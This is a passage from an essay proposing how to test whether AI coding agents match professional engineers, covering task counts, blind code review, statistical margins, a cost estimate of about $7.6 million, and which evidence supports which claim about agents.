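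For the human sample, 200 professional engineers would each do one task from every activity, so two people would attempt each task. The results would show how much engineers differ and how much each engineer's performance varies across activities. The organizers would set the time limit and rules on tools in advance and pay people enough to persist with hard tasks.

The agent would attempt every task five times. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that also uses five runs and reports the best and worst along with the average, so a buyer can see how consistent the agent is. Repeated runs can't replace additional tasks, though. In Real-SWE, each agent had eight runs on each of ten tasks, and the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8 percent of the time. If those 80 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points. If the agent always succeeded on some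 tasks and always failed on the others, the margin would be about 30 points.

Experienced engineers who know the codebases would then review the human and agent submissions without knowing which was which. They would also judge some older code that the projects had accepted, as in METR's (2026) study of SWE-bench patches, to show how strict they are. Two reviewers would judge each submission to measure how often they disagree.

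The organizers would also follow 200 accepted changes for a year, half from people and half from the agent, and record defects, reverts and maintenance time. They can do this only if some of the companies and projects agree to use the code.

An organization that sells neither models nor training data should run the test. It would publish the rules beforehand and the result whatever it was, and it would not let the agent's developer withdraw after a bad run. Money is the main obstacle. Shibaev and colleagues point out that researchers get little reward for maintaining benchmarks, and they suggest grants, including some from industry. If developers contribute, they should pay into a common fund before anyone knows the results.

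The following cost estimate uses the rate of $144 an hour for expert work from METR's research and the 40 hours of work that went into each FrontierCode task. The other quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 700 tasks, 40 hours each | 28,000 | $4.03 million |
| 1,400 human attempts, 8 hours each | 11,200 | $1.61 million |
| 3,500 agent runs at $10 each | | $0.04 million |
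| 2,800 submissions, two half-hour reviews each | 2,800 | $0.40 million |
| Following 200 changes, 10 hours each | 2,000 | $0.29 million |
| Five staff for a year at $250,000 each | | $1.25 million |
| **Total** | **44,000** | **$7.62 million** |

The review estimate covers all the human attempts and two of the agent's five runs on each task. The total leaves out the cost of licensing private code. Including longer projects would be expensive, since the total would rise to about $14 million if an average human attempt took 40 hours instead of eight.

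Running the agent costs much less. Tamindir reports that in DeepSeek's comparison, the average cost of a DeepSWE task ranged from $0.20 for DeepSeek's own model to between $6 and $12 for Opus 5. Very long tasks cost more. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 spent $251 rebuilding a program that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At that price, 3,500 runs would cost about $880,000. Because the tasks and human results would already exist, testing a second agent would cost only about $240,000 at $10 per run, not counting the follow-up.

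Even this test would have limited precision. If we count only one attempt per task for each side, the margin of error for the overall difference would be about 5.5 points, so an agent would have to score about half a point higher than the engineers to pass with an allowance of 5 points. The extra attempts and the task-by-task comparison would reduce that margin. For a single activity, the margin would be about 12 points, so the test could detect a serious weakness but not a small one.

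### Matching the evidence to the claim

A developer could reasonably object that hardly anyone will pay for all this, and that some results would be for an agent that was a year out of date. Nobody demands such evidence from human engineers either, and a firm may hire one after a few interviews and a short programming exercise.

But an interview works partly because human skills tend to go together in familiar ways, and nobody has shown that an agent's skills do. After the interview, firms still review a new engineer's code, give out responsibility gradually and can end the job after a few months. A firm that hires someone is therefore claiming only that the person is worth trying under supervision, and it can make the same claim about an agent on similarly modest evidence.

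| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Agent A is better than agent B at these tasks | Both attempt the same new tasks with the same budget, and a task-by-task comparison favors A |
| The agent is worth using here under supervision | The company's engineers judge its work on a few dozen recent changes |
| The agent implements features as well as professionals | Engineers attempt the same unseen tasks, reviewers judge the code blind, and the agent passes a non-inferiority test |
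| The agent does software engineering at human level | The same for every main activity, with a minimum for each and a later follow-up |
| The agent can work without human review | All of the above, and a very low rate of serious failures in real use |

The evidence for the first two claims is fairly cheap. Running one of Snowflake's 65 tasks once costs as little as $0.24 with a small model, so running each task three times would cost about $47, not counting the work of preparing the tasks. Shibaev and colleagues similarly match the test to its purpose. They accept a single benchmark score for quick checks during development, but recommend trials with people for a narrow use such as a company's private codebase. For the most capable models, they suggest open-ended events such as hackathons, with teams randomly assigned to different AI assistants.

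The last claim needs a different kind of evidence because serious failures may be rare. Even the 700-task test is too small to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent causes a serious failure in fewer than one change in 1,000. To show that, a company would have to observe about 3,000 independent changes without a serious failure.

Rejecting a broad claim costs less than supporting it, since one clear failure is enough. A skeptic could start with the activity where an agent seems weakest. If that were review, writing 100 tasks and having two engineers attempt each one would cost about $800,000 at the rates above. If the agent scored 30 points lower than the engineers, the claim of human-level software engineering would fail, and the other six activities would not need testing. If the agent did well, it would be worth paying to test the next activity.
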